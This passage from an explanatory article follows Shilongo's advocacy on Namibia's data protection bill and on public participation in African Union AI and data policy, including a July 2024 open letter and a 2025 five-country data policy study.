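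Meanwhile, the government has continued to plan new uses of biometric data. In *Cabinet yet to finalise data protection bill*, Amutenja reported on a proposed electronic identity card that would store biometric and demographic data for use in banking, health care and other services. The information ministry would not commit to passing the bill before the card was fully introduced, and argued that the constitution and international standards could protect privacy until then. Those standards do not give cardholders a local regulator to complain to.

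Drafts of the bill that predate Shilongo's essays came closer to her proposals than any other known version. According to IPPR, these drafts had a part on data subjects' rights that included a right to compensation and a provision headed "Representation of the data subject". Both were missing from the draft she criticised. Restoring them would let people harmed by a controller claim damages and might let someone else act for them, but a Community Data Worker would also need a continuing role in informing the community and helping the regulator.

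The 2023 version appears to have kept the complaints system. *Securing Data Privacy* (2024), a summary by the law firm ENS, says that anyone can complain and that the Supervisory Authority can secure settlements. It lists fines and imprisonment among the penalties but mentions neither compensation nor a community representative. In August 2025 the IPPR researcher Frederico Links told van der Walt that the public had not yet seen the latest version. Links still hoped to contribute once the minister tabled the bill, but warned that bills usually become law quickly after that point.

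## Public participation in African Union AI and data policy

Shilongo has also tried to open African Union (AU) policymaking to the public. The two AU policies most important to her work are the AU Data Policy Framework and the Continental AI Strategy.

Research ICT Africa, Shilongo's former employer, drafted the AU's Data Policy Framework. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from member states, endorsed it in February 2022. According to Mozilla Foundation and GIZ's *Call for Proposals*, the framework is meant to build inclusive data economies that respect human rights, with rules similar enough for data to move between countries. GIZ, a German government agency for international development, supports the AU's work on data.

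The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out fifteen areas of action, ranging from regulation and ethical principles to computing power, skills and investment. The AU asks member states to write national AI strategies. In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner responsible, urges them to speed up "domestication", which means turning a continental policy into a national one.

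Without that step, neither document does much for an individual, who could not take a bank to court for ignoring the AI strategy.

### The open letter of July 2024

Shilongo produced the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA)'s *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government*, dated 22 July 2024, with Irene Mwendwa, executive director of the civic technology organisation Pollicy, and Tabani Moyo, regional director of MISA, which campaigns for free expression. They praise the AU's "visionary leadership" but point out that national implementation of its strategy is only a recommendation. They argue that success depends on whether member states turn the strategy's objectives into binding national policies.

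They asked all heads of state to participate fully in their coming meeting, the AU Assembly, and to discuss and adopt the AI strategy there. The Assembly would also consider the African Digital Compact, a common African position on digital policy for negotiations at the United Nations. They asked the chairperson of the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to stress how important it was for member states to implement the Data Policy Framework. They also asked the Commission and the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, to establish "improved pipelines" for partnerships with civil society organisations and African communities.

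The request for pipelines matters most for participation, but it is also the vaguest, and AU officials could have agreed to it without changing anything. The producers did not say whether they wanted a minimum consultation period, seats on a working group or a duty to publish comments.

The producers say close to 45 organisations and individuals signed. The published list has 41 names besides the producers' own, including Paradigm Initiative, the Women of Uganda Network, Equal Namibia, Tech Global Institute and several members of a union of African content moderators. Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution signed as a consulting expert on the AI strategy.

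### Adoption before the letter

The request to the heads of state was already out of date on 22 July. Communications ministers had endorsed the strategy at an online meeting on 11–13 June. According to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), a press release from the end of that meeting, the strategy and the compact would go to the Executive Council for adoption in July. The release did not mention the Assembly of heads of state.

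The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the strategy and the compact at its session in Accra on 18–19 July (*Decisions*, 2024), and the published strategy gives that session as its date of adoption. The letter followed three days later, when the decision was already public. Arthur-Mensah (2024) had reported it for the Ghana News Agency on 19 July in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*.

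The producers had probably drafted the letter and collected signatures before the session in Accra. But in a follow-up essay in August, they were still waiting for news of an Assembly where they had expected heads of state to adopt the strategy. The next ordinary Assembly met on 15–16 February 2025, according to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2025). The June press release had named the right body, but the producers' confusion shows how hard the AU's procedures are to follow, even for people who campaign on them. The other two requests were still timely because they concerned what should happen after adoption.

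It is unclear whether the AU ever replied. The producers had received no response by the time they wrote their essay. Shilongo mentioned the letter again in her forecast for 2025 but did not mention a reply.

### The dispute over consultation

Shilongo and her co-authors were much more critical in the essay than in the letter. In February 2024, the Executive Council had told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy. The Commission then announced online consultations at short notice, held them from 19 to 24 April, and set 25 April as the deadline for written input. Shilongo and her co-authors wrote that this timeline was too short and the process not transparent enough. They accepted that AI was developing fast but argued that the AU must still follow its founding treaty, which includes popular participation among the union's objectives.

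The AU described the process more favourably. In its 2024 notice announcing the consultations, *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy*, it said it aimed to develop the strategy through a "consultative and participatory process" and opened the sessions to all stakeholders. In June it said it had consulted a wide array of them.

The notice largely supports the complaint about time, however. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation within Africa and abroad. For each of these four themes, the AU planned a short introduction, a half-hour panel and one hour for questions and comments. If each theme had a single session, people across the continent had four hours in total to speak. They had until the day after the final session to respond in writing to anything new they heard there.

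The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), marked as a version for validation, seems to date from 9 May, two weeks after the comment forms closed. Officials may have read every comment by then, but they had little time to revise a long policy document in response.

The complaint about transparency is partly right. The AU circulated a concept note for the April consultations, but the essay acknowledges that in 2021 it shared a version of the Data Policy Framework with the public during a consultation that was almost as short. The difference affects what people can contribute. A women's rights group that sees only the theme "addressing and mitigating AI risks" can ask the AU to take discrimination seriously, but with a draft it can point to the paragraph that fails to do so and suggest new wording.

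A Kenyan technology policy network posted the May draft of the strategy online, so people with the right contacts could have read it before ministers approved it. The African Union presented the adopted text on its website on 9 August, three weeks after the session in Accra.

The contributors listed in the final strategy are mainly officials from AU bodies, member states, regional economic communities and United Nations agencies, which suggests that these institutions had the most influence. UNESCO provided technical support. The list also includes three people without an affiliation and two from "ECOSOC", which is probably the AU's own advisory council for civil society, but it names no independent campaign group. Such groups took part in April, and MISA made a written submission, but the strategy does not record what effect they had.

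### The producers' own failure and their missing allies

The producers also criticised themselves. Several signatories of the letter had asked them for a copy of the adopted strategy, which means that some had urged heads of state to adopt a text they had not read. "We take responsibility for further normalising the lack of transparency", the producers wrote. They could have avoided the problem by sending round the May draft or telling people that the final text was not yet available.

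They were surprised that only two international institutions, Mozilla and Tech Global Institute, had offered support or engaged with them about the letter. They wondered whether other processes were under way in parallel, and whether African participation in African AI policy depended on someone else setting the agenda. Mozilla's support is weak evidence of wider international interest, because Shilongo was one of its fellows at the time.

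One likely explanation is that the largest international organisations did not need an open letter to reach the AU. UNESCO staff contributed to the strategy, and the African Union credits GIZ with financial and technical support for the Data Policy Framework. Organisations with such access have little reason to sign a public appeal to a partner, and signing might harm the relationship. If so, the letter showed a difference in access that better publicity would not have removed.

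The producers still hoped to work with international allies. They suggested using the United Nations Summit of the Future in September 2024 to discuss what fair global cooperation would involve. They also wanted development organisations to support the Pan-African Parliament's visits to countries that had not ratified the AU's convention on cyber security and personal data protection. The second suggestion was probably more useful for people seeking enforceable rights, because a convention, unlike the AI strategy, binds the states that ratify it.

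### Did AI policymaking become participatory in 2025?

In her forecast for 2025, Shilongo gave the AU more credit, calling its consultation on an AI white paper and roadmap perhaps its best effort to involve Africans. She cited the extensive consultation period and the AU's work with its panel of experts on emerging technologies. She also acknowledged the Commission's later series of workshops, but said none of this was enough. AUDA-NEPAD's *Roadmap* (2025), published that February, is probably the final version of the roadmap she meant.

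Shilongo was hopeful because AI raises a broad range of problems, because AI developers at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning gathering, had also called for wider participation, and because she thought the AU's 2025 elections were an opportunity for new ways of working. She did not say what would count as participatory, but a fair test is whether people outside government could see a draft policy and get it changed.

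According to Research ICT Africa's *Built with Gambians, for Gambians*, an interview with the researcher Mpho Moyo, The Gambia became the first country to incorporate the AU Data Policy Framework into national policy when it validated its data policy on 3 July 2025. GIZ had commissioned Research ICT Africa to help. The team first brought together two ministries with overlapping responsibilities for data, which signed an agreement to coordinate their work. It then held 29 interviews with people in government, universities, civil society and business, and approached women and civil society organisations directly because they were under-represented in official meetings.

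The most participatory stage came at the end, when more than 70 people met in Banjul for two days and read the draft line by line. Small groups debated each section, and the full meeting then accepted, rejected or refined each provision. The researchers revised the text overnight and brought it back for confirmation in the morning. In the AU's April 2024 sessions, by contrast, participants could raise concerns but had no say over the wording.

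This is Research ICT Africa's account of its own project, and the participants were representatives of organisations, not a cross-section of Gambians. The policy concerns data more than AI. Moyo warned that implementation lags across Africa because countries lack money and skills, so good attendance at a workshop does not mean that Gambians will notice a difference from the policy.

Mozambique may be following a similar path. GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa* describes an "inclusive, participatory reform process" behind Mozambique's first national data governance policy, including a meeting in Maputo to validate the draft. GIZ supports such reforms, so it is not a neutral judge of them. Its role in both countries also suggests that thorough consultation still depends on outside money. Two days of line-by-line debate require a venue, travel and skilled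 staff, which a small ministry may not be able to afford on its own.

The evidence on AI policy is weaker. In 2025, the AU held a high-level dialogue on AI in Ethiopia with participants from more than 40 African countries, including civil society, according to PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*. However, a summit with heads of state and ministers is poorly suited to revising a policy.

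Delegates at another summit signed the Africa Declaration on AI in April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration* reports commitments to national policies in line with the continental strategy, and a proposal for a platform for countries to share knowledge. Both would help spread the strategy, whether or not the public had a say in it.

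Elsewhere, participation took the usual form of comments on an official draft. CIPESA, an experienced organisation, for instance, responded in detail to Kenya's draft guidance on AI and emerging technologies. It warned that a rule on sending personal data abroad could force organisations to keep data inside Kenya, and recommended following the AU Data Policy Framework. Shilongo's 2025 fellowship was meant to help smaller groups produce roughly this kind of response.

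In 2026, GIZ's *From Policy to Practice* reported that African data regulators had met in June to learn from one another. Plantinga, Shilongo and their colleagues had recommended this kind of learning, but it involves officials rather than the people their decisions affect. Shilongo's forecast came true for a data policy in The Gambia, but there is little sign that it did for AI policy across the continent.

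### The 2025 study of data policy in five countries

Shilongo spent part of 2025 leading a study of how Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Zambia and Eswatini were putting data policies into practice. Mozilla and GIZ supported it through the Data Governance in Africa Research Fund, which they set up to promote domestication of the AU Data Policy Framework.

The fund offered four grants of $10,000 each to researchers based in Africa. Applicants had to choose one of four subjects: trustworthy data systems, the public value of data, aligning policies across sectors, or support for innovation. Mozilla and GIZ preferred empirical research and expected a human rights-based approach. Each researcher would plan how to collect and analyse data, share progress in workshops with Shilongo, and present the results to policymakers.

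More than 240 people applied, according to Aliyu, in *Nigeria’s data protection in focus as Mozilla, GIZ launch Pan-African research*. The fullest news report on the project, by Namundjembo, in *New study aims to reform Africa’s data policies*, says that it began in June 2025 and would last six months. The four researchers had separate subjects:

| Researcher | Country | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mardiya Siba Yahaya | Ghana | How women entrepreneurs in informal markets use digital tools and data |
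| Solomon Okedara | Nigeria | Gaps in the enforcement of data protection law |
| Mary Gichuki | Kenya | Consistent data policies in the financial sector |
| Emsie Erastus | Zambia and Eswatini | How regulators balance public and private interests, and how commercial aims affect human rights |

Shilongo told reporters that the project was "not about copying models from elsewhere" and would build on Africans' own experience and community knowledge. Each researcher could pursue a problem that mattered locally, which suits that aim but means that the results will not support a ranking of the five countries. Okedara's work on enforcement in Nigeria, for example, cannot show whether Ghana's regulator does better.

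The clearest early result came from Okedara, who, Namundjembo writes, found a trend in Nigeria of authorities monitoring private companies while government institutions avoided accountability. If a private clinic and a state hospital both leaked patients' records, the regulator might pursue only the clinic. Nigeria has had a Data Protection Act since 2023, so a new law alone would not solve this. Okedara called for independent regulators, which is hard to demand of a government that benefits from weak oversight.

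The researchers presented further results at an event for journalists and civil society groups in Windhoek in September 2025. Dwight Links reports in *Data Governance from an African Perspective* that Yahaya had compared Ghana's data policies with the experience of women who trade in its markets. She found the national policy vague about what it would do for ordinary people. A trader who relies on a phone for maps and payments would learn little from such a policy about who holds her data or how to complain.

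Gichuki reported that 38 African countries, about 70%, had data protection laws, but only 29 had laws on access to information. She said the two kinds of law should complement each other, which is close to Shilongo's argument for linking the two regulators in Namibia. Gichuki also warned that some government agencies could close media outlets for failing to comply with these laws. Shilongo expressed a similar fear in her essay on journalism.

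Links reports no results from Zambia or Nigeria, although researchers studying each country attended. The grant period was due to end on 31 October 2025, and Mozilla and GIZ required the researchers to make their reports public. No final report from any of the four appears to be available. Without one, readers cannot tell how many traders Yahaya spoke to or which cases Okedara examined, and policymakers in the five countries have only brief news accounts to work from.
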